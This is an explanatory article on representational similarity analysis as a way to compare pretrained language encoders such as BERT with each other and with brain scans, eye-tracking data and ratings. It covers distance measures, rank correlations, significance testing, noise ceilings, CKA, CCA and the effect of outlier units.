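# Representational Similarity Analysis as a tool for interpreting pretrained language encoders

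## Language encoders, human measurements and the problem of comparing them

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that respond to the same items, such as a brain and a computer model. For each system, it measures how similar the responses to different items are, then checks how closely the two patterns of similarity agree. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis*. In the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, began using it to study language encoders.

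An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vectors are useful for many tasks, but nobody assigned a meaning to the individual numbers, and looking at them one by one reveals very little. RSA lets researchers compare an encoder's vectors with syntax trees, another encoder's vectors, brain scans or readers' eye movements.

### What an encoder produces

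A pretrained encoder is a network that developers train on a large body of ordinary text before anyone applies it to a particular task. During training, the network receives text with something missing and predicts the missing part. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the millions of internal numbers that determine its output) so that the next prediction is slightly better. Developers do not supply rules of grammar, so any grammatical information in the vectors is a by-product of this training.

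The computation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and computes a new vector for each word, mixing in information from the other words in the sentence. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between "river bank" and "bank loan". Researchers can copy the vectors from any layer, so a network with 24 layers gives 24 sets of vectors for the same sentence.

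Much of the work that brought RSA to language encoders used ELMo and BERT, both from 2018. ELMo consists of two networks that process a sentence word by word, one from left to right and the other from right to left; each learns to predict the word that comes next in its own direction, and ELMo joins their vectors together. BERT, which came from Google, processes all the words at once. During its training the developers hid some of the words, and the network learned to fill them in from the words on both sides. The larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and outputs 1,024 numbers per word at each of them. (Strictly, it outputs a vector per token, and a token can be a piece of a rare word.)

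Language encoders such as BERT differ from the models behind current chatbots. Chatbot models learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and they generate text by repeating this prediction. In most of them, the vector for a word therefore contains no information about the words that follow it, whereas BERT's vector for the same word draws on the whole sentence. BERT outputs vectors rather than text, so a user who wants to sort reviews into good and bad ones trains a small classifier on those vectors.

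Encoders produce one vector per word, so the number of vectors varies with sentence length. To compare sentences, researchers must first reduce each one to a single vector, usually by mean pooling, which averages the word vectors element by element. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2019) uses mean pooling for both BERT-large and ELMo. Averaging discards word order, except where the layers have already encoded it in the word vectors. In ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, but in higher layers their averages differ.

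BERT offers a second option, the vector for its CLS token (short for "classification"), a marker that begins every input and stands for no word. The network computes this vector as it does for any word, and because the vector draws on the entire sentence, some researchers use it as the sentence vector. It may not be a good summary, however. BERT's original training used the CLS vector to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text, and a vector can be good for that without capturing much else about the sentence.

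### What measurements of people produce

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each. A scan of the whole brain covers tens to hundreds of thousands of voxels (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). A researcher normally picks a region and estimates how strongly each voxel in it responded to a given sentence. The list of these estimates is the region's activity pattern for the sentence, and it may run to thousands of numbers. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, stress that the estimates should stay fine-grained, because smoothing the signal across neighbouring voxels makes them look more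 alike than they are.

Eye tracking measures how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, usually a fraction of a second before they jump ahead or, now and then, back. If a reader looks at a word for 200 milliseconds, moves on, and later returns to it for another 150, the first-pass duration is 200 milliseconds, because it counts only the time before the eyes first leave the word. The total fixation duration includes every visit, so it is 350 milliseconds. Psychologists use these times as a sign of effort, since readers tend to look longer at rare words and complicated syntax. To turn the word durations into one figure per sentence, Abdou and colleagues averaged each word's duration over the readers, summed the averages across the sentence and divided by the sentence's length.

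A rating task is simpler still. Participants might rate how natural each sentence sounds from 1 to 7, which gives one number per sentence, or judge how similar two sentences are, which gives one number per pair.

### Why the numbers do not line up

The obvious tool for relating two sets of measurements is a correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Three coefficients recur in the RSA literature, all ranging from −1 (the lists move in opposite directions) through 0 (no association of the kind the coefficient measures) to 1.

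In an invented example, four sentences have difficulty ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and readers spend an average of 210, 230, 220 and 300 milliseconds per word on them. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line. To calculate it, one multiplies each rating's distance from the average rating by the matching duration's distance from the average duration, adds up the products, and divides the sum by a measure of the spread of both lists. Here it is 0.82. The Spearman coefficient is the Pearson coefficient calculated on ranks. The durations become 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the result is 0.80.

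Kendall's coefficient compares how two measures order each pair of items. Four sentences make six pairs. If the sentence with the higher rating also has the longer duration in five of them, and the order is reversed in one, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This version, called tau-a, includes tied pairs in the denominator, although they add nothing to the numerator.

If the last sentence took 900 milliseconds instead of 300, the Pearson coefficient would drop to 0.78, but the other two would not change because the order would be the same. Nili and colleagues recommend rank coefficients for comparing brains with models because the fMRI signal may be a distorted reflection of neural activity, and rank coefficients do not assume a linear relationship.

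Each of these coefficients requires two lists of equal length whose entries correspond one to one. A BERT vector and a brain activity pattern do not meet that condition. Suppose the brain region has 2,000 voxels and the BERT vector has 1,024 numbers. Dropping 976 voxels would make the lengths equal, but the pairing would still be arbitrary, and listing the voxels in a different order would change the result. Two copies of BERT trained from different random initial weights have the same problem. Their vectors are the same length, but the seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other.

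A reading time is even harder to compare with a BERT vector, because a single number cannot be correlated with a vector. Over many sentences, one could correlate the reading times with each of BERT's 1,024 numbers in turn, but this would produce 1,024 separate correlations rather than one measure of how the whole vector relates to reading times.

One remedy is to estimate a mapping, for instance a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the encoder's vector. Many researchers do this, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry* that such mappings can be difficult to establish and generally require a separate set of data.

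The more common tool in NLP is the probe, or diagnostic classifier. Researchers train a classifier or regression to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from an encoder's vectors. If it predicts well on sentences outside its training data, the vectors contain information about that property. Neuroscientists do much the same with voxels and call it decoding.

Abdou and colleagues illustrate the problem with five sentences, each represented by a neural language model's internal state, a weighted count of its words, and readers' fixation times. The question is whether the fixation times correspond more closely to the model's states or to the word counts. A probe does not answer this directly, because it relates one set of vectors to one chosen property.

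### Comparing similarities instead

The solution came from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how a mental representation relates to the object it represents. They pointed out that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The relations among representations should therefore resemble the relations among the objects. They called this resemblance a second-order isomorphism, where "isomorphism" means sameness of structure.

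RSA removes the mismatch between encoder vectors and human measurements by comparing dissimilarities between sentences. For example, given the sentences "the cat slept", "the kitten dozed" and "the minister resigned", one can calculate how dissimilar BERT's vectors are for each pair. One can do the same with brain activity patterns, comparing them voxel by voxel within one region, and even with reading times, where the dissimilarity is the difference in milliseconds. There are now three numbers for each system, one per pair of sentences, and because the pairs are the same across systems, the numbers can be meaningfully correlated. With more sentences, the numbers fill a square table called the dissimilarity matrix, and RSA correlates one such matrix with another. This loses some information, since two sentences can have similar reading times for unrelated reasons, and no later step can tell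 those reasons apart.

In the 1990s, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, at the University of California, San Diego, applied this reasoning to artificial neural networks in response to a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that meaning in a neural network depends on position, so two concepts are similar if their activation vectors are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that one could not say when two networks had the same space of meanings without first knowing that the dimensions of the two spaces meant the same thing, which was the problem the theory was meant to solve. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) replied that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same relative distances to the other points in their own spaces, regardless of what the dimensions mean. One can test this by correlating the two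 sets of distances.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four input formats and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. Among networks with the same input format, every correlation between internal distances was above 0.87. Across three of the formats, the correlations were still above 0.8. One of those three formats had correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two before training, so learning the same task had made the networks more alike than their inputs were. Correlations were somewhat lower for the fourth format, which encoded little more than a sample's place in the list.

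The networks had only three internal units each, and all of them learned the same five labels. There were few ways to arrange the colours, so one should not expect such high agreement from large networks with less constrained tasks. But the experiment did answer the objection, because Laakso and Cottrell measured the similarity of two networks without interpreting any dimension of either.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned the comparison of distances into a general framework for neuroscience and named it representational similarity analysis. They wanted to connect three branches of the field, which were the measurement of brain activity, the measurement of behaviour, and computational modelling. They identified the obstacle described above, that testing a model against brain data required specifying which unit of the model corresponded to which recorded cell or voxel. The same problem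 arose in comparing fMRI with electrical recordings, one person with another, and one species with another. Dissimilarity matrices made all of these comparable. As a demonstration, they took fMRI responses to pictures of objects, from early visual cortex and from a region associated with faces, and compared them with computational models that ranged from very simple to complex.

The 2008 paper acknowledges that the analysis has deep roots in psychology, and *Representational maps in the brain* (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024) credits other work with first formulating it and first applying it to human fMRI data. Noda and colleagues single out as influential a study in which Kriegeskorte and his coworkers showed humans and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The researchers measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, using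 fMRI in the humans and single-cell recordings in the monkeys. Voxels in a human brain have no counterparts among a monkey's recorded cells, but the two dissimilarity matrices were strikingly similar, with the objects falling into much the same groups.

Language encoders pose the same problem, and NLP researchers soon used RSA for a variety of comparisons. In 2017, Grzegorz Chrupała and colleagues compared a network's representations of speech, text and images, and in 2019 Chrupała and Afra Alishahi compared sentence encoders with syntax trees. Samira Abnar and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings. Abdou and colleagues used eye-tracking data, and reported that the sentences readers spend longest on are also those whose similarity to other sentences changes most from one layer of BERT to another.

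## How representational similarity analysis is computed

An RSA study presents the same n stimuli to every system it compares. For a language encoder, the stimuli are usually sentences. The researcher takes one vector per sentence from the layer of interest, which gives a table with n rows and one column for each unit (each number in the vector). A brain region gives a similar table with voxels as columns, and both tables must list the stimuli in the same order.

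The researcher then picks a measure of dissimilarity and applies it to every pair of rows within one table to fill that system's dissimilarity matrix. The diagonal is all zeros because a stimulus does not differ from itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half. For n stimuli, all the information is therefore in the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. Four sentences give 6 entries, and the 2,368 sentences that Abdou and colleagues used give about 2.8 million. The researcher lists these entries in the same order for both systems and correlates the two lists. The correlation coefficient is the RSA score.

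### Measuring dissimilarity

Let u and v be the vectors for two sentences. Their dot product, u·v, is the sum of the products of their matching elements. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u, and ū is the mean of its elements. Three common measures are:

- Euclidean distance = ‖u − v‖ = √Σ(uₖ − vₖ)²
- Cosine distance = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)
- Correlation distance = 1 − ((u − ū)·(v − v̄)) / (‖u − ū‖ ‖v − v̄‖)

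Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, and runs from 0 (same direction) through 1 (perpendicular) to 2 (opposite). Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its elements, which makes it equal to 1 minus the Pearson coefficient across units.

The three distances can differ for the same pair of vectors. If u is (1, 2, 3) and v is (3, 4, 5), the Euclidean distance is 3.46 and the cosine distance is 0.017. The correlation distance is exactly 0 because v is u with 2 added to every element.

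Abdou and colleagues chose correlation distance because it removes differences in the mean and variance of the patterns. Correlation distance can mislead when responses are weak. If two stimuli barely activate a brain region, their measured patterns consist mostly of noise and hardly correlate, so their correlation distance is close to 1 even though nothing in the region distinguishes them.

An encoder with fixed weights returns the same vector whenever it processes the same sentence, but two scans of a person reading that sentence never match exactly. This noise raises the measured distances between brain responses. If responses to some stimuli are noisier than others, it raises some distances more than others and creates structure that is not in the brain. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, avoid this with a cross-validated distance.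 They take the difference between two stimuli's patterns in one scanning run and the same difference in another run, then calculate the dot product of the two differences, correcting for noise that voxels share. Because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other, its contribution averages out to zero. Unlike a true distance, the estimate can be negative when two stimuli evoke the same response, which is one reason researchers prefer the word "dissimilarity".

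### A worked example

Suppose two systems have processed sentences a, b, c and d, and the six distances in each are as follows.

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| ac | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| ad | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
| bc | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| bd | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| cd | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

In both systems, a is close to b, c is close to d, and the two pairs are separated from each other. The systems differ in which pair is closer together and in whether a or b is farther from c.

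When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. Four of the six entries differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886.

Kendall's tau-a compares every pair of entries, and six entries form 15 pairs. The order is the same in X and Y for 13 pairs and reversed for 2, so tau-a is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.733. The gap between 0.886 and 0.733 comes only from the coefficients' different scales, so scores from studies that used different coefficients are not directly comparable.

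Multiplying all of Y's distances by ten gives 2, 5, 7, 6, 8 and 1. The ranks stay the same, so neither rank coefficient changes, and squaring the distances would not change them either. The Pearson coefficient, 0.948 here, also stays the same after the multiplication, but squaring would change it.

The calculation must exclude the diagonal. Adding its four zeros to each list would raise Spearman's coefficient from 0.886 to 0.974, even though they provide no information about whether the systems agree.

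### Changes that leave the score alone

An RSA score depends on an encoder's vectors only through the distances between them, so some changes to the vectors do not affect it. The distance measure determines which ones. In the table, each change applies to the vectors of one system, and "changes" means that the score generally changes, except in special cases.

| Change to the vectors | Correlation distance | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
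|---|---|---|---|
| Put the units in a different order | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Multiply all vectors by one positive number | Same score | Same score | Same score |
| Rotate all vectors together | Changes | Same score | Same score |
| Add the same vector to every sentence | Changes | Changes | Same score |
| Multiply each sentence's vector by its own positive number | Same score | Same score | Changes |
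| Add a different constant to each sentence, the same in all its units | Same score | Changes | Changes |
| Stretch a single unit | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Rotating the vectors doesn't change cosine or Euclidean distance, because both depend only on lengths and angles. It can change correlation distance, which also depends on each vector's mean over units. For example, subtracting the means from (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions, so the correlation distance is 2. Rotating the original vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both become (−0.5, 0.5) when their means are subtracted, so the correlation distance is 0. The cosine distance is 1 before and after the rotation.

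Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a comparison of networks should ignore rotation. They note that reordering a network's units, which is a special case of rotation or reflection, does not change what the network computes. They add that when the random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations does not affect how training is likely to proceed. On their argument, correlation distance is a slightly awkward choice for comparing two encoders, because it treats the direction in which all units rise together differently from every other direction.

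### Tied predictions and tau-a

Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a when some of the models being compared predict ties and others make finer predictions. Ties are common in hypothesis matrices. For example, if a theory predicts only that sentences are similar when they share a type and dissimilar otherwise, every entry is either 0 or 1.

When a measurement is noisy, a crude hypothesis can correlate with it better than the true distances do. For the four sentences, suppose that X's distances are the truth and that a noisy measurement swaps the values for ad and bc. Spearman's coefficient between the true distances and the measurement is then 0.771. A crude hypothesis matrix that puts a and b in one group and c and d in another, with 0 for pairs within a group and 1 for pairs across groups, has a higher coefficient of 0.828. The noise changed only the order of distances across groups, and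 the crude matrix gives all of those pairs the same value.

With tau-a, the true distances score higher than the crude hypothesis, 0.600 to 0.533. The crude hypothesis leaves 7 of the 15 comparisons tied, and ties add nothing to its score. Nili and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated brain data. Spearman's coefficient ranked two category models significantly above the model that had generated the data, while tau-a ranked the generating model first.

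Matlab's function for Kendall's coefficient calculates tau-b rather than tau-a. Tau-b adjusts for ties and, like Spearman's coefficient, is biased towards crude models. Tau-a is slow to compute on large matrices, so Schütt and colleagues propose rho-a, the average value that Spearman's coefficient would take if ties were broken at random. Rho-a has a direct formula, and in their tests the rank coefficients distinguished between models about equally well.

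When no model predicts tied distances, Nili and colleagues consider Spearman's coefficient a good alternative to tau-a. Encoder layers rarely produce ties, so the choice matters less when comparing two layers. Abdou and colleagues used tau-a for such a comparison, but they correlated the two matrices row by row, with one row per sentence, instead of correlating all the entries above the diagonal together.

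### Testing whether a score could be chance

Each sentence in the example contributes to three of the six distances, so an unusual vector for sentence d affects ad, bd and cd together. The six entries are therefore not independent, and a standard test, which assumes independence, does not apply. That test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.017, because 12 of the 720 possible orders of six numbers give a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.886.

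A permutation test deals with this by shuffling sentences instead of distances. The researcher randomly reassigns the stimulus labels in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the score. Repeating this shows which scores arise when the sentences in the two systems are matched at random. Four sentences have only 24 orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. In the example, no order scores higher than the correct one, but swapping a and b in system Y gives the same score, 0.886. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, which is five times the figure from the standard test and above the usual threshold of 0.05.

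Nili and colleagues advise using at least seven stimuli, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways. Their software requires 20 for this test. Twenty stimuli have too many possible orders to try them all, so researchers use a large random sample.

Schütt and colleagues warn against reading a significant score on a permutation test as support for the particular model that produced it. They observe that correlations between dissimilarity matrices tend to be positive even for very different systems, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them. They recommend comparing the model with alternatives, which a permutation test cannot do. Its null hypothesis is that the matrices are unrelated, whereas comparing models requires testing whether two models that are both related to the data are equally good.

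### Generalising to new sentences and new people

Most researchers want to draw conclusions about sentences in general, but their stimuli are only a sample. They can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a score depends on that sample. They draw n stimuli at random from the original n, allowing repeats, then rebuild both matrices and recalculate the score. After a thousand or more draws, the spread of the scores approximates the spread they would see with fresh samples of sentences. If one draw from the example is a, a, c and d, the pair aa has a distance of 0 in both systems. Such pairs would inflate the score, so Schütt and colleagues leave them out.

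Many studies skip this step and test only whether a result holds across participants. To simulate the consequences, Schütt and colleagues created two models that predicted brain data equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a smaller sample of those stimuli. A valid test should find one model better in at most 5% of experiments. Tests that accounted only for variation between participants did so far more often, and the rate rose as participants were added, up to 60% with 40 participants. More participants give a more precise estimate of the difference between the models on the chosen stimuli, but that difference exists only because of which stimuli were chosen. Tests that also resampled the stimuli found one model better in fewer than 5% of experiments.

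Resampling stimuli and participants together introduces the opposite error. The true variance of a score has three parts, one from the choice of participants, one from the choice of stimuli, and one from measurement noise. A bootstrap over participants alone already includes the noise, and so does a bootstrap over stimuli alone. Schütt and colleagues showed that a bootstrap over both counts the noise three times. Their correction combines the three variance estimates so that the surplus cancels:

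Corrected variance = 2 × (variance over participants + variance over stimuli) − variance over both

In simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 stimuli. With fewer stimuli, the bootstrap over stimuli tended to overestimate the uncertainty, which makes a test conservative but still valid. Comparing two fixed encoders involves no participants, so a bootstrap over sentences is sufficient.

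### The noise ceiling

To interpret a model's score against human data, researchers also estimate the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would reach. The ceiling is below 1 because people differ from one another and measurements are noisy. Researchers report it as a range.

To compute the upper bound, researchers average the participants' dissimilarity matrices and correlate the average with each participant's matrix. If they use Spearman's coefficient, they convert the entries to ranks before averaging. No other matrix can have a higher average correlation with those participants' matrices. This bound is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. To compute the lower bound, researchers leave out one participant, average the others' matrices, correlate that average with the omitted participant's matrix, and repeat this for every participant. This bound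 is too low because an average over a limited number of people only approximates the true matrix.

If the ceiling runs from 0.28 to 0.35, a model that scores 0.30 explains about as much as the data allow, even though 0.30 looks weak on its own. A model that scores 0.12 on the same data misses much of the real structure. Nili and colleagues add that when the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1, researchers need better measurements to detect the model's remaining faults. Calculating the ceiling requires a separate matrix for each participant, so researchers who have only group averages cannot do it.

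Most of these procedures are now available in rsatoolbox, an open-source Python package that van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues describe in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. They have developed it publicly since 2019, and it shares no code with the earlier Matlab toolbox by Nili and coworkers. The journal eLife published the paper as a preprint with public reviews. One reviewer praised the range of methods but pointed out that the paper recommends only a few of the toolbox's measures, and asked when a researcher should prefer the others.

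### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019 for comparing artificial networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures. Like RSA, CKA compares relations between stimuli, but it uses dot products instead of distances.

Let X and Y be the two systems' tables of vectors, with n rows each. The first step is to subtract from every unit its mean over the stimuli. Then K = XXᵀ is an n-by-n table that holds the dot product of every pair of stimuli in the first system, and L = YYᵀ is the same for the second. In its usual linear form,

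CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² √Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the sums run over all entries, and ‖·‖ applied to a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between K and L, treated as two long lists of numbers, and it runs from 0 to 1. Other measures of similarity, known as kernels, can take the place of the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried one that emphasises close neighbours and got similar results in most experiments.

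The squared Euclidean distance between stimuli i and j equals Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so one can calculate the distances used in RSA from K, and K from the distances. Unlike RSA, CKA includes the diagonal of K, uses the size of the entries and not just their order, and does not subtract the average entry before comparing the lists. One version of RSA corrects for the dependence between entries by "whitening" the list, which means transforming it so that the errors in its entries no longer correlate. Applied to squared Euclidean distances, with a cosine in place of a correlation, this version gives exactly the linear CKA value, provided the measurement noise is independent and equally strong for all stimuli.

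The ordinary versions of linear CKA and RSA can give quite different scores for the same data. In the earlier example, four sentences have difficulty ratings of 1 to 4 and reading times of 210, 230, 220 and 300 milliseconds. Each system has a single unit, so linear CKA is the square of the Pearson coefficient between ratings and times, which is 0.68. The RSA score is 0.48, using absolute differences as distances and Pearson's coefficient to compare them.

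### Canonical correlation, and when the measures agree

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is older and takes a different route. It searches for a weighted sum of the first system's units and a weighted sum of the second system's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the stimuli. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with those it has already found, and continues until it has one coefficient for each of the p₁ units in the smaller system. A common summary is the mean of the squared coefficients:

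R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … ) / p₁

Because CCA can choose any weights, its result does not change under rotation or any reversible stretching or skewing of the space. One argument for this flexibility is that the next layer of a network can undo any such change by adjusting its own weights, so the network's output can stay the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that this scale is consistent between networks trained from different starting weights, so a measure that ignores it loses meaningful information.

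They also proved that if a system has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure that ignores all reversible linear changes generally gives the same value whatever the vectors are. With 500 sentences, CCA could therefore match one of BERT-large's 1,024-unit layers perfectly to almost any other system of that width, including one filled with random numbers. RSA and CKA do not have this limitation. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, reduces the problem by first discarding the directions in which the vectors vary least.

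The relation between CCA and CKA becomes clear when one breaks each system's vectors down into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much of the variance they carry. Let uᵢ be the pattern of the i-th component over the stimuli in the first system, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its variance (up to a constant factor). Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second system. Then

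- CCA: R² = Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p₁
- Linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA and CCA both add up the overlaps between components, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of the two components, while CCA weights them all equally. If the variance is spread evenly over the components, the two measures agree up to a constant that depends on the number of units. They can diverge more as the variance becomes less even. For example, if two systems share the same two components, with variances of 100 and 1 in the first system and 1 and 100 in the second, CCA gives the maximum score of 1 and CKA gives 0.02. Euclidean distances in the two systems would also depend mostly on different components, so an RSA score based on them would tend to be low.

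*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses the same decomposition. It describes CKA as very similar to CCA, with extra terms for the variances, and notes that its analysis applies directly to RSA on centred data. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) classifies measures by mechanism, separating those that compare matrices of pairwise similarities, as RSA and CKA do, from those that first align the two sets of vectors and those that compare each stimulus's nearest neighbours.

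How much the choice of measure matters depends on the type of network. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random weights and tested whether each measure could match a layer in one copy to the same layer in another, by picking the layer with the highest similarity. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the mean squared CCA coefficient and 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. When they repeated the test on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, the differences largely disappeared. All the measures did reasonably well, and CCA was one of two that did slightly better than the rest. CKA's large advantage on image networks is therefore weak evidence that CKA, or RSA, is the better measure for language encoders.

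## What can change the score without changing what is encoded

An RSA score depends on the information in an encoder's vectors, how much of the vectors each piece of information takes up, and which sentences the researcher chose. Two encoders can therefore get a low score even if they contain the same information, or a high score even if they have little in common.

### Units with very large values

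Training often leaves transformers with a few units whose activations are on a much larger scale than the rest, and this can affect all three common distances.

Suppose three sentences have the vectors u = (1, −1, 1, 50), v = (−1, 1, −1, 50) and w = (1, −1, 1, 5). In the first three units, u is identical to w and the exact opposite of v, so its cosine distance on those units alone is 0 from w and 2 from v. Including the fourth unit reverses the order, with u now at a distance of 0.044 from w and 0.002 from v.

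Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a text-generating transformer, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was above 0 in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This uneven spread is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh corrected for it by subtracting each layer's average from the similarities measured there. The correction makes layers comparable on average similarity, but it doesn't change the RSA score, because subtracting the same number from every entry of a matrix leaves its correlation with another matrix unchanged.

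A high average similarity between sentences does not necessarily harm an RSA score. A unit with the same large value for every sentence pushes all the similarities towards 1 without changing their order much. Units with large values harm the score when those values also vary from sentence to sentence.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested how much a single unit can affect cosine similarity in four transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 units per word. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, removed the unit that contributed most to the average cosine similarity, and recalculated the similarities. They then computed r², the share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones account for. If no single unit matters much, r² is close to 1. The table gives their figures for the last layer and, for comparison, for Word2Vec, an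 older method that assigns each word one fixed vector.

| Encoder | Average cosine similarity | Share due to one unit | r² after removing that unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 |
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 |

In BERT's layer 11 the r² was only 0.046, so a single unit almost entirely determined which words counted as similar. GPT-2 looks better in the table than it should, because up to three units drive its similarities and removing one leaves the others in place. With Euclidean distance, removing BERT's highest-variance unit gave an r² of 0.434 in layer 11 and 0.990 in the last layer. Two people studying BERT's last layer with different distance measures could therefore reach different conclusions from the same vectors.

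The dominant units, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. This could make mean-pooled vectors depend partly on sentence length. For example, if a unit has the value 100 at the full stop and 0 elsewhere, its average is 20 in a sentence of five tokens and 5 in a sentence of twenty. Timkey and van Schijndel worked with single words and did not test this effect. The possibility is a reason for caution about Abdou and colleagues' results, since they combined mean pooling with correlation distance, which is about as sensitive to extreme units as cosine distance.

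*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) locates extreme values in a few fixed units and mostly on start tokens and tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, much as in the 2021 study. But the size of these values varies widely between newer models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), they reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model of similar size. In models with very large values, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers, while the other models need hundreds of directions to account for as much.

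Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how well 19 similarity measures' scores for sentence pairs matched labels in seven datasets, using 19 encoders with up to seven billion weights. In the nine encoders whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, a rank-based measure's correlation with the labels was 0.053 higher than cosine similarity's. In the other ten, the best alternative to cosine gained only 0.001. Removing the ten leading directions from the nine concentrated encoders cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by 10%. This is a single-author preprint and the gains are small, but the control with random directions makes it fairly convincing that concentrated variance explains them. The type of model did not reliably predict whether variance was concentrated. Multilingual BERT,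 for instance, had well-spread vectors.

#### Remedies, and what they discard

Standardisation puts all units on the same scale by replacing each value x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are that unit's mean and standard deviation over a large sample of text. A rank-based distance instead ranks the values within each vector before correlating them, so the distance is 1 minus the Spearman coefficient across units. In the example, the distance from u to w becomes 0 and that from u to v becomes 0.67, which restores the right order. Using Spearman's coefficient to compare two finished dissimilarity matrices does not have this effect, because the large units have already distorted the distances.

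Timkey and van Schijndel tested the remedies against human ratings of word similarity from four datasets. Standardisation worked best, improving the match in all layers except BERT's early ones. Using ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, whereas the raw vectors had seemed to get worse towards the last layers. So if a linguistic property appears to fade in the last layers in an RSA study, it may still be encoded there but hidden by a few units.

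Standardisation magnifies units that hardly vary, including any that carry only noise. It also makes the distances depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the vectors beforehand would change the score. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a comparison of networks should ignore rotation, which is a reason against standardising.

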